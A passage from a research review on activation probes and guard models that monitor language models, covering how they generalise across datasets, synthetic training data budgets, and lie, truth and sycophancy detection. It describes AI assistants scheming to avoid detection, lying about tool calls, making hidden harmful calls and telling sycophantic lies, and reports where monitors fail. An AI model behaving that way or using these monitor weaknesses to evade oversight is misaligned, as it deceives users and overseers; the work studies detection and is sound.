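An accuracy of 70% is still low. A monitor that is wrong three times in ten would be useless on traffic that is nearly all harmless. The accuracy is low partly because the labels record whether an answer is true, while the probe can only detect what the model has learned, and models of this size haven't learned many of the answers. The probe on Mistral-7B reached a higher accuracy, 77.1%, with difference of means. On Llama-2-13B the figure was 73.9%, barely above the 72.7% from asking the model. All three models date from 2023, and Liu and colleagues tested no model with more than 13 billion parameters.

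Training on more tasks helped the fully fine-tuned model more than it helped the probes. On new tasks, the fine-tuned model did worse than the probes when trained on one task, but seven to eight points better when trained on all 14. Some of that improvement was in the activations themselves. When Liu and colleagues took the logistic regression probe trained on the original model and applied it to the fine-tuned one without retraining, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.2%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions about activations, and there too the largest mixture of training data gave the best results in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. The larger mixtures had more examples as well as more datasets, however, and the size of the benefit varied by model and task.

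More training data can't help a probe when the activations hardly contain the answer. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that need several steps to check, such as how many of five named cities are in Germany, or equations with three operations. True and false statements overlapped heavily in the activations, and probes trained on simpler statements transferred poorly. The activations did contain some signal for the five-city task, since a probe trained on it reached an AUROC of 0.82, but a probe trained on the two-city version reached only 0.57 on the same task. They didn't train a probe on a mixture of these tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gap more varied data would close.

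### Diversity or a similar dataset?

The more datasets a training pool contains, the more likely it is that one of them resembles the test data. A probe could then do better on a held-out dataset without having learned anything more general. This could happen with the five datasets that Mahadik and Skapars (2026) used in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* to train probes for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on Llama-3.2-3B. The datasets formed two clusters, and a probe trained on one dataset transferred very well within its cluster but poorly to the other. In a leave-one-dataset-out test on these five, the training pool would always include a dataset similar to the held-out one, so a high score would be weak evidence that the probe would work on a sixth dataset outside both clusters.

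Even a large training pool can lack data similar to the test data. David and colleagues trained probes to detect malicious prompts, using 28 datasets at a time and holding out another for testing. The best type, an attention probe, averaged an AUROC of 0.918 on the held-out dataset, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. On some held-out datasets, all five types of probe failed. Accuracy on one of these, APIGenMT, was below 3% at the fixed threshold, which the researchers attribute to an extreme shift in the scores.

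Liu and colleagues' results are some evidence against similarity as the main explanation. If similarity mattered most, adding other datasets for the same task should have helped a great deal, but it raised logistic regression by only two points and lowered difference of means by one. However, different tasks can also resemble each other, and the study has no comparison that separates the two explanations.

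Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, ran such a comparison, but on guard models, not probes. A guard model is a whole language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained theirs on about 85,000 conversations that deliberately left out seven kinds of bad behaviour by an AI assistant:

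- complying with jailbreaks;
- lying about tool calls that failed or tools that don't exist ("missing tools");
- making harmful tool calls without telling the user ("hidden tool calls");
- writing insecure code;
- scheming, where the assistant plans harm in its reasoning and tries to avoid detection;
- extreme sycophancy;
- trying to control the user.

Each guard model's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of safe conversations like those in its training data. At that threshold, a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind (its recall), but an average of only 31% across the seven new kinds.

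To test the effect of diversity, they held out one kind of failure and added the other six to the training data in two ways. For the "union", they trained six guard models, each with one added kind, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. For the "all-but-one" model, they trained a single model with all six added kinds.

If the held-out failure resembles one of the six, both methods benefit. For instance, training on hidden tool calls raised the Gemma 2 9B model's recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. The union also caught 28.4%, and the all-but-one model caught 30.7%, so almost all of the improvement can be attributed to one similar dataset. For scheming, however, the all-but-one model caught 81.6% of the conversations, while the best model with one added kind caught 57.5% and the union caught 58.4%. The all-but-one model must have learned something from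 the combination that none of the six models had learned separately.

The table shows percentage recall for Gemma 2 9B, followed by the average difference between the two methods across six Gemma and Qwen models of different sizes.

| Held-out failure | Nothing added | Union | All-but-one | Average change from union, six models | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 | +17 points | 6 |
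| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 | +8 | 4 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 | +2 | 4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 | −2 | 2 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 | −5 | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 | −5 | 1 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 | −8 | 0 |

Only scheming detection improved on all six models. Detection of hidden tool calls improved by 15 to 17 points on the three Gemma models but changed little on the Qwen models. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on diverse training data alone to catch failures they haven't foreseen.

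The test puts the all-but-one model at a disadvantage, though, because each of the six models in the union may flag a different 1% of safe conversations, so the union could raise up to six times as many false alarms. Some of the losses in the table might disappear if both methods had the same false-alarm rate. Someone building a monitor would also care about the improvement over adding nothing, whatever its cause. On Gemma 2 9B, the all-but-one models caught an average of 52% of the held-out failures, up from 31%. If new failures tend to resemble known ones, a bigger pool is useful even if it helps only because it includes a similar failure.

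It is unclear whether probes would show the same pattern. Fine-tuning changes the activations, so a guard model can learn new features from a varied training set, while a probe can only reweight the features already present. That may be why fine-tuning gained more from diversity in Liu and colleagues' experiment. If so, a probe might gain even less than these guard models did.

Feng and colleagues also tested a detector that reads activations, but it isn't a probe for harm. It measures how unusual a conversation is. They took the guard model's final-layer activations on safe training conversations and computed their average μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the entries vary together. The detector's score for a new activation h is its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

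distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

This distance gives more weight to deviations along directions in which the safe activations vary little. Adding a weighted version of it to the Gemma 2 9B guard model's score raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8% across familiar and new kinds of unsafe conversations, and from 31% to 38% on the seven new kinds alone.

The detector doesn't distinguish unusual conversations from harmful ones. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the combined monitor flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard model alone flagged none. After they added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the detector, the combined monitor's figure fell to 7.6% and recall stayed the same. So few examples made such a large difference only because the researchers knew which kind of data to add.

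### What a larger pool can cost

Pooling can lower accuracy on the original data, as it did in the two-feature example. It is less clear how much accuracy real probes lose, because Liu and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include probes trained on each test dataset alone.

Adding a dataset to the training pool can also make transfer worse, even when it looks closely related to the test data. When Liu and colleagues added the summarisation dataset CNN Daily Mail, accuracy on XSum, another summarisation dataset, fell from 75.8% to 67.7% for the difference-of-means probe and from 78.7% to 58.2% for the fine-tuned model. Logistic regression improved slightly, and adding XSum improved all three methods on CNN Daily Mail.

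Pooling data from different sources can make a classifier worse by creating a new shortcut. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers that detect disease in medical images. Adding images from a second hospital often made the classifier worse, even when it made the training data more similar to the test data. Each hospital's images have their own artefacts, and if the disease is more common at one hospital, those artefacts predict the disease. Balancing the data so that the disease was equally common in both sources sometimes solved the problem.

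If someone adds a dataset of jailbreaks without any harmless prompts in the same style, a probe can learn to detect the style instead of the harm. Liu and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by including right and wrong answers from every source, which takes more work than collecting existing datasets.

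## How many kinds of data does a probe need, and how many examples of each?

When training data is limited, including more kinds of data means having fewer examples of each. Liu and colleagues found that their probes did about as well with 10 examples per dataset as with 800, which is a reason to favour more kinds. But they studied only one concept, truth. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared three concepts and found that the best balance depends on the concept.

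### Learning curves for three concepts

The three concepts are whether a situation is high-stakes, whether an assistant's reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Checkervarty tested probes on fourteen datasets, four for each of the first two concepts and six for the third, with 6,462 conversations in total. Each dataset represents one kind of conversation. For high-stakes situations, the kinds are chatbot conversations, clinical documents, doctor–patient dialogues and requests to an agent that uses software tools. For instruction following, each kind is a different way to fail, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a document the user supplied, or answering an earlier question instead of the latest one.

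Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic examples, with eight random draws at each size. Four language models wrote the examples from two kinds of prompt. The general prompt contained only a definition of the concept and an example, while the detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test data. The main results are for layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B, and Checkervarty used three smaller models as a check.

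The table gives AUROC, averaged over the test datasets and the four generators. The last column uses the general prompt, and the others use the detailed one.

| Concept | 10 examples | 80 examples | 590 examples | 590 examples, general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Harmful replies | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Instruction following | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

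Probes trained on real data from the test sources scored about 0.98 for every concept. The activations therefore contain the information needed to detect each concept, and the lower scores in the table come from training on synthetic data.

To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where A(n) is the AUROC with n training examples, L is the starting score, U is the level the curve approaches, and k controls how steeply it rises. When n = m, the denominator is 2, so the probe has made half of its eventual gain. Checkervarty calls m the half-gain size. Its median was 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following.

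A finished probe needs considerably more data than the half-gain size, m. If k = 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes 9m examples, or about 200 when m is 22 and about 1,500 when m is 164.

The fits are also rough, because each one estimates four unknowns from six or seven training sizes. For a third of the curves that rose, the 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten. The medians, including the figure of 164, cover only cases in which the probe learned something. They leave out 68 curves that hardly rose at all, 49 of them for instruction following, where the probe never did better than guessing.

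The concept and the test dataset together explained 42% to 45% of the variation in the logarithm of m. The generator, the probed model and the level of detail in the prompt together explained less than 10%. Within instruction following, though, the generator mattered as much as the test dataset. With 80 examples, data from Llama-3.3-70B gave an AUROC of 0.80 and data from DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 0.72. With 590 examples, the Llama data gave 0.88 and the DeepSeek data gave 0.93. Someone who chooses a generator from a small pilot could therefore choose the wrong one for a larger training set.

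The order of the concepts was similar on the smaller models. High-stakes probes levelled off early on all of them, while instruction-following probes were still improving after 350 examples on the two mid-sized models and learned almost nothing on Llama-3.2-1B. Checkervarty did use some real data for all of these probes, deciding when to stop training with between 290 and 1,908 labelled examples per concept from the same sources as the test data. Someone without deployment data couldn't do this and might get worse results.

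### Why instruction following needs more

A probe for instruction following might need more data because each kind of failure is harder to learn, or because examples of one kind do little to help with the others. To test these explanations, Checkervarty trained probes on three versions of the data for each test dataset: only the kind of failure in that dataset, all kinds, and all kinds except that one. Checkervarty summarised the results with three statistics.

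- R is the half-gain size for the mixed data divided by the half-gain size for the matching kind alone. It measures how many mixed examples are worth one example of the right kind.
- G is the gain in AUROC without the matching kind, as a share of the gain from the mixed data.
- T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the other kinds in the same collection.

Suppose a probe needs 10 examples of the matching kind to reach half of its gain, and the mixed data has six kinds in equal parts. If the other five kinds are useless, the probe needs 60 mixed examples to get 10 useful ones, so R = 60/10 = 6. If all six kinds are equally useful, any 10 examples are enough, so R = 1.

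Checkervarty calculated the statistics for generated data, which a language model had first sorted by kind, and for real data from the same sources as the test datasets. The table gives medians, so R differs from the ratio of the two half-gain sizes beside it.

| Concept | Data | Half-gain size, matching kind | Half-gain size, mixed | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | Generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
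| | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | Generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| | Real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Instruction following | Generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

A probe needs about the same amount of data to learn a single kind under every concept, with half-gain sizes between 7 and 17. The concepts differ mainly in how much training on one kind helps with the others. On generated data, instruction following needs about ten times as many mixed examples as the other two concepts, but only about 1.6 times as many examples of a single kind. On a logarithmic scale, weaker transfer between kinds accounts for 79% of the gap in mixed examples on generated data and 66% on real data.

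A probe for high-stakes situations, then, hardly needs training data from every kind of conversation. One trained on chatbot conversations, dialogues and tool requests can classify clinical documents without having been trained on any. For instruction following, leaving the matching kind out of the training data removes a third of the gain on generated data and half on real data. A probe trained on real examples of needless refusals performed close to chance on every other kind of failure. It had presumably learned to recognise refusals, which doesn't help detect whether a reply contradicts a document. Checkervarty built those refusals from a template, which would have made them especially easy to recognise.

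This difference doesn't show up in the angles between probe directions. Checkervarty computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind, and these directions were about as far apart for high-stakes situations as for instruction following. Directions that are far apart can still transfer. In the earlier example, the datasets share a signal but have different shortcuts. If each shortcut is twice as long as the signal, the directions from two datasets have a cosine of only 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, or an angle of 78°. Each direction still contains the signal, so it gives positive examples from the other dataset a higher average score than negative ones. Whether that is enough to separate them depends on how much the scores vary within each class.

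Mixing examples from several generators can still help when the kinds of conversation are interchangeable. With the general prompt, 590 examples from a single generator gave an AUROC of at most 0.90 on high-stakes situations, while 50 examples from each of the four generators gave 0.94. The same mixture made little difference for harmful replies. For instruction following, it did worse than Llama-3.3-70B's examples alone on four of the six test datasets.

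Checkervarty concludes that whether one kind of data can substitute for another depends on the concept. The difference between concepts could also come from how Checkervarty divided them into kinds. The high-stakes kinds are different settings in which the probe makes the same judgement, but the instruction-following kinds are different mistakes. If someone divided instruction following by setting instead, with the same mistake in emails, medical questions and code, a probe might transfer well between kinds. *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* (2025) supports this possibility. It identifies a direction that predicts whether a model will follow an instruction and that transferred well to new tasks but not to new types of instruction. A developer listing the kinds of data a probe needs should therefore include the different ways an example can be positive or negative,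 as well as the places it might come from.

### Estimating the budget

R would tell a developer how much mixed data to generate, but measuring it requires full learning curves and labelled test data. T needs only one collection sorted by kind. Checkervarty therefore proposes estimating R from T with

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

where K is the number of kinds. This is a straight line between two extremes. If T = 1, the kinds are interchangeable and R = 1. If T = 0.5, a probe trained on one kind can only guess on the others, and R = K. Multiplying the estimate by the half-gain size for a single kind gives the half-gain size for the mixed data.

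On real data for instruction following, T is 0.59 and K is 6, so R = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, compared with a measured value of 4.7. On generated data, T is 0.80, so R = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3.0, but the measured value is 5.3, or 6.3 if one first takes a median for each test dataset. The error in the budget is larger. With 11 examples per kind, the rule predicts a half-gain size of about 33 mixed examples, but the measured median is 117.

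The rule probably fails on generated data because T is too high there. Examples from the same generator may share stylistic features that help a probe transfer between kinds but are absent from real conversations. When Checkervarty tested the same instruction-following probes on the real test datasets, T fell from 0.80 to 0.66, which would give an estimate of 4.4. But the same correction makes the estimate for high-stakes situations worse, raising it from 1.1 to 2.2 when the measured value is 1.2. It also requires labelled real data, and a developer who has that can measure transfer on it directly.

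The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured R on twelve of fourteen test datasets for real data and eight of thirteen for generated data. A constant guess of R = 2.5, which ignores T and was chosen with hindsight, would do almost as well, at eleven of fourteen and seven of thirteen. T puts the three concepts in the right order, but it doesn't predict which datasets within a concept need more data.

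The rule is therefore more useful for deciding whether a concept needs broad coverage than for calculating how many examples it needs. Even the ordering is based on only three concepts, studied by one researcher, and nearly all the tests of coverage and prompting used one type of probe on one layer of Gemma-3-27B. A developer relying on generated data should treat the estimate as a minimum when T is well below 1, and keep adding examples until the score on whatever real data is available stops rising.

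### Synthetic data and a few real examples

Checkervarty took the high-stakes concept and its four test datasets from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), in which McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on particular words. So they first had it write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with varied topics, people and possible consequences. It then wrote a message for each situation in a chosen language, tone, length and style. Finally, they removed ambiguous examples and ones that a classifier could label too easily from word counts.

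The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, where a classifier based on word statistics did much worse. But at a 1% false alarm rate, they caught only 43% of high-stakes cases. Since GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, these figures partly measure agreement with GPT-4o, though its labels agreed well with human ones.

McKenzie and colleagues also trained probes on a single language, tone, length or style and tested them on the others. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. This fits Checkervarty's finding that a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes example also works on the others, although in McKenzie's test the same model wrote all the data.

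A small number of real examples from the target source improved the probe substantially. In a blog post about the study, McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples raised average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it to over 0.97. Checkervarty's results suggest that more synthetic data would not have the same effect, because probes trained on it stop improving at a lower AUROC, however many examples are added. With real training data of the matching kind, the fitted curves levelled off at an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. With generated data of the matching kind, the median level was between 0.84 and 0.96, depending on the concept.

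The synthetic data still helped. Probes trained on it first and then on real examples did better than probes trained only on real examples, even when there were 256 real examples. Training in two stages also worked slightly better than mixing all the data together. Even with each real example included five times, 32 of them would have made up only about 2% of the mixture. Once a probe has trained on examples from the target source, that source is no longer out-of-distribution, so the gains don't show how well the probe would do on another source.

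The number of examples a probe needs also depends on how it pools activations across tokens. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, a probe that averages the activations over all tokens did best when training sets were small. Probes that weight some tokens more heavily needed more data to overtake it. Checkervarty's half-gain sizes come from one of these weighted designs, so a simpler probe might need fewer examples.

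### When positive examples are scarce

Developers can't always collect as many positive examples as they want. A model that rarely lies, for example, may produce thousands of honest answers and only a handful of lies. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether extra negative examples can make up for having few positive ones. They trained probes to detect spam emails on Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers on Llama-3.3-70B, using as few as one positive example. They compared balanced training sets with sets that included 1,750 negative examples for spam or 340 for dishonesty. For most types of probe, they weighted the examples so that both classes counted equally.

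With one to ten positive examples, the extra negatives raised average AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty for the five best types of probe. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

A difference-of-means probe gives some intuition for why the benefit fades. With p positive and q negative examples, chance variation in the probe's direction is proportional to 1/p + 1/q. With five of each, this sum is 0.4. Raising the negatives to 1,750 lowers it to about 0.2, the same as with ten of each. More negatives can't lower it below 0.2, because the five positives alone contribute that much. With 100 of each, the sum is already only 0.02, so adding negatives, which can at most halve it, makes little difference.

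The extra negatives did not clearly help on a new source. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, AUROC rose by 0.012 with one to ten positives, but the share of spam caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positives, AUROC fell by 0.011 and the share of spam caught fell by 5.9 points. The extra negatives all came from the same collection of emails, so they could reduce noise but gave the probe no information about how ordinary text messages differ from spam.

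The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini to write more spam based on the few real positives. On emails, doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and the detection rate at 1% false alarms by 10.4 percentage points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real ones. With ten or twenty times as many positives as they started with, performance generally fell, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were very similar, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o-mini's style. On text messages, three to five times as many positives tended to help, but larger multiples didn't help consistently and sometimes made the probes worse.

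## What if the concept is not one direction in the model?

Pooling datasets cancels what they don't share, so it helps only if the model represents the concept the same way across them. For a concept as broad as deception, it might not. A model lies both when it endorses a user's wrong answer and when it hides an insider trade, but its activations in the two cases may differ from honest ones in unrelated ways. Truth and deception are the best test case because researchers have run more transfer experiments on them than on any other concept.

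Poor transfer between two datasets doesn't show that they share nothing. Suppose, as before, that the difference between the class averages is s + c₁ in one dataset and s + c₂ in another, where s is the shared signal and both shortcuts are at right angles to it. A difference-of-means probe trained on the first dataset separates the class averages of the second by

(s + c₁)·(s + c₂) = |s|² + c₁·c₂

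If the shortcuts are opposed strongly enough, this is negative and the probe ranks the classes backwards, even though both datasets contain s. Yoo and Skapars found a less extreme case with lies about insider trading. As with sandbagging, their role-play data contained a signal that carried over, but they needed labels from the test dataset to isolate it. Isolating it raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929.

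A probe trained on pooled datasets can also do well when the datasets share no signal. Suppose there are k kinds of lie, each shifting the activation along its own direction by d standard deviations, with all the directions at right angles. Adding up the k directions gives a single probe that detects every kind. Its score also includes noise from every direction, so the separation falls to d/√k. With d = 4, AUROC is 0.998 for one kind, 0.921 for four and 0.760 for 16. But with ten kinds and d = 10 it is still 0.987, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of a shared signal. Testing the probe on a kind of lie left out of training would again distinguish the two cases.

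### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from some that work in every domain to others that work in only one. The researchers mainly used Llama-3.3-70B, averaging the activations at layer 33 over the tokens of each response. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional (facts within a story) and ethical. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements of each kind except the ethical ones, which came from an existing dataset.

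They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again, adding a biography of an expert user who believed a particular answer. A response counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. Each lie had a control with the same question and biography, except that the user preferred the model's original answer.

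For "expectation-inverted" lies, the prompt was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". True statements then counted as lies, because the user had asked for false ones.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. These probes also transferred to some existing tests of deception, but scored only about 0.55 on the two new sets of lies. In the other direction, a probe trained on sycophantic lies scored 0.60 on definitional statements, and one trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. Llama-3.1-8B showed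 a similar pattern.

The score of 0.28 shows that the probe learned a signal that the two kinds of data share, but with opposite sign. The labels of the expectation-inverted set are the opposite of literal truth, so a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0 when trained on that set and tested on the others, or vice versa. With the labels flipped, 0.28 becomes 0.72. The combined probe can't be relying on literal truth alone, since that would give the wrong answer on one of its training sets.

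The researchers take the combined probe's success as evidence that general truth directions exist. But they trained and tested the probe on the same domains, so it could be a sum of separate detectors, like the one in the invented example. They raise this possibility themselves to explain a steering experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, in which they pushed the model along different truth directions while it compared right and wrong answers to factual questions. Domain-specific directions raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, but they suggest that the model uses the specific directions more than the general one.

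Erasing directions gives more direct evidence for a mixture. The researchers removed all linear information about truth for one kind of statement, then retrained the probes on the other kinds. Each retrained probe still classified its own kind perfectly and still transferred to some other kinds, but it now failed on others, so the kinds must share several partly overlapping directions. In another test, they removed the directions that worked across domains, one after another. Each domain still had directions that classified its own statements well but classified those of other domains at close to chance.

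Truth must involve more than one direction, because something was left after one was removed, and the directions for the five kinds can't all be unrelated, because the kinds transferred to one another. But a direction that separates true from false statements in only one dataset could also be a shortcut. Since Gemini wrote most of the statements, some of the "domain-specific truth directions" could be quirks of how it writes false ones. The steering results are some evidence against this for the directions tested.

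Training a model can also change whether two kinds of lie share a direction. Probes trained on the factual statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed the same gap, but only when the researchers used a much stronger penalty on large weights. It therefore makes sense to test again whether a probe transfers after a model is retrained, even if the probe's data hasn't changed.

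### Predicting transfer from the angle between probes

The ordinary angle between two truth probes is a misleading measure of how similar they are, because activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along most others. In the Llama-3.3-70B data, fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions matter much, so two probes can have very different weights on the rest and still give nearly the same scores. Earlier studies found that truth probes trained on different tasks point in nearly perpendicular directions, and some researchers concluded from these angles that models have several distinct notions of truth.

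The remedy is to weight each direction by how much the test data varies along it. If u and v are the directions of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, then

weighted cosine = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv))

Suppose two probes have directions u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3), and the data has variance 100 along the first entry and 1 along the second. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes look almost opposed. But the weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, and the probes rank most examples similarly.

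In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, u was the probe being transferred and v was a probe trained on the new data. A straight line fitted to the weighted cosines explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Three of that paper's researchers, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), tested the relationship more widely in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, using 24 datasets on truth, gender and general language tasks, three models, and several layers of the largest one. R² for the weighted cosine was above 0.93 in every case, while for the ordinary cosine it fell as low as 0.06.

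They also explain why the line is nearly straight. Let d be the gap between the transferred probe's average scores for the two classes of new data, in standard deviations. If the classes are the same size and the scores within each are normally distributed, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the probe trained on the new data is close to the best possible linear probe and separates the classes very widely, then

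weighted cosine ≈ d/√(4 + d²)

For d = 0, 1 and 2, AUROC is 0.50, 0.76 and 0.92, and the weighted cosine is 0, 0.45 and 0.71. Both flatten at a similar rate as d grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

The derivation also makes the prediction less impressive than it sounds, because the weighted cosine depends on d, which measures how well the transferred probe performs on the new data. Calculating it is therefore close to measuring AUROC itself. The calculation also needs labelled examples of the new data to train the comparison probe, and anyone who has those can test the old probe on them directly. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for lie detectors for Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine explained 82% of the variation in transfer and the ordinary cosine 19%, but the simple correlation between a probe's scores and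 the labels explained 93%.

The weighted cosine is more useful for correcting the mistake of treating perpendicular probes as evidence of separate concepts. The ordinary cosine is near zero for most pairs of truth probes, even pairs that transfer almost perfectly. The weighted cosine's R² also depends on the type of probe, and fell to 0.79 when Ying and colleagues used difference-of-means probes for comparison.

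### Lies and honest answers in the same words

Al Zami and colleagues used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four open models told in several settings. In the hardest setting, the model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. It lies by saying that it doesn't, although it has shown elsewhere that it does. On these lies from Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark's own probe, which reads layer 20, has an AUROC of 0.12. When Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at layer 40, it scored 0.936.

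Neither number is strong evidence of how the model represents lying. Of the 139 lies, 125 deny knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Some random directions also detect this difference, and at layer 40 the best 2.5% of random directions score above 0.926. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.926 into 0.074, so very low scores are just as easy to get by chance.

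The researchers therefore compared only replies consisting of exactly "I do not know the answer." They tested two directions, neither of which needed labelled lies. One, a persona direction, is the difference between the model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. Mahadik and Skapars had introduced this method with eight deceptive and seven honest roles. Al Zami and colleagues added four roles that falsely deny knowledge and six honest ones.

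To find a knowledge direction, they had an AI assistant, Claude Opus, write 60 questions that the model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after every question and subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. The table gives AUROC on denials with the same wording or, for Gemma, the same opening sentence.

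| Model | Persona direction | Knowledge direction | Top 2.5% of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | above 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.760 | 0.840 | above 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.518 | 0.602 | above 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | above 0.622 |

With the wording held fixed, the persona direction was no better than a random direction that happened to score well on Llama and Qwen, and barely better on the other two models. The knowledge direction did better on three models, though only narrowly on Qwen, and failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials still answer different questions, so the knowledge direction could be responding to the topic. On Llama, an ordinary supervised probe at the same layer did about as well, scoring 0.779.

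The persona direction did much better across all kinds of lie. On Llama, probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the other five, while the persona direction averaged 0.916. It also beat single-dataset probes on Mistral and Gemma, but on Qwen it scored 0.453, compared with 0.559 for those probes. So a direction that detects many kinds of lie can be nearly useless for one kind when the wording no longer reveals the lie.

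The same study includes the held-out test that was missing for the combined truth probe. On Llama, a probe trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth averaged 0.850, up from 0.732 for single-dataset training. Without the denials of knowledge, the figures were 0.915 and 0.758. A sum of unrelated detectors couldn't produce this gain, so many of these lies must share a signal. Some of the gain may still come from similar datasets in the pool.

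Al Zami and colleagues also made the role-play more varied by having the characters answer 150 questions from ten families instead of the original 30. This lowered average AUROC on the benchmark from 0.899 to 0.881, and the best single family scored 0.911. They contrast this with the finding in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a pooled probe matches the best single-domain one.

The two tests are not very similar, though, because the question families are ways of eliciting a character rather than kinds of labelled lie. Picking the best family also required the benchmark's labels, and the pooled questions still beat six of the ten families.

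Most of the loss came from the denials of knowledge, and the researchers trace it to questions on which an honest character truthfully says "I don't know". Because these questions include honest denials, training on them should make the direction rely less on wording. On the identically worded denials, the larger set did slightly better, at 0.739 against 0.721. The added variety may have removed a reliance on wording that happened to work on the full benchmark.

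One direction doesn't capture everything even within the denials of knowledge. A probe trained on that dataset scored 0.949, and adding a persona direction based on the new roles raised the score to 0.978.

### Role-play and confounded training sets

Some failures that look like evidence for several truth directions may come from the training data. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models to questions with a clear factual answer. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from *1984*. The researchers count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the model says by default, even if it suits the character.

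In this data, the prompt alone reveals the label, because only the characters lie. So the researchers also placed both responses after the character's prompt and ran the probes again. A probe that had only learned to recognise a suspicious prompt would fail this test.

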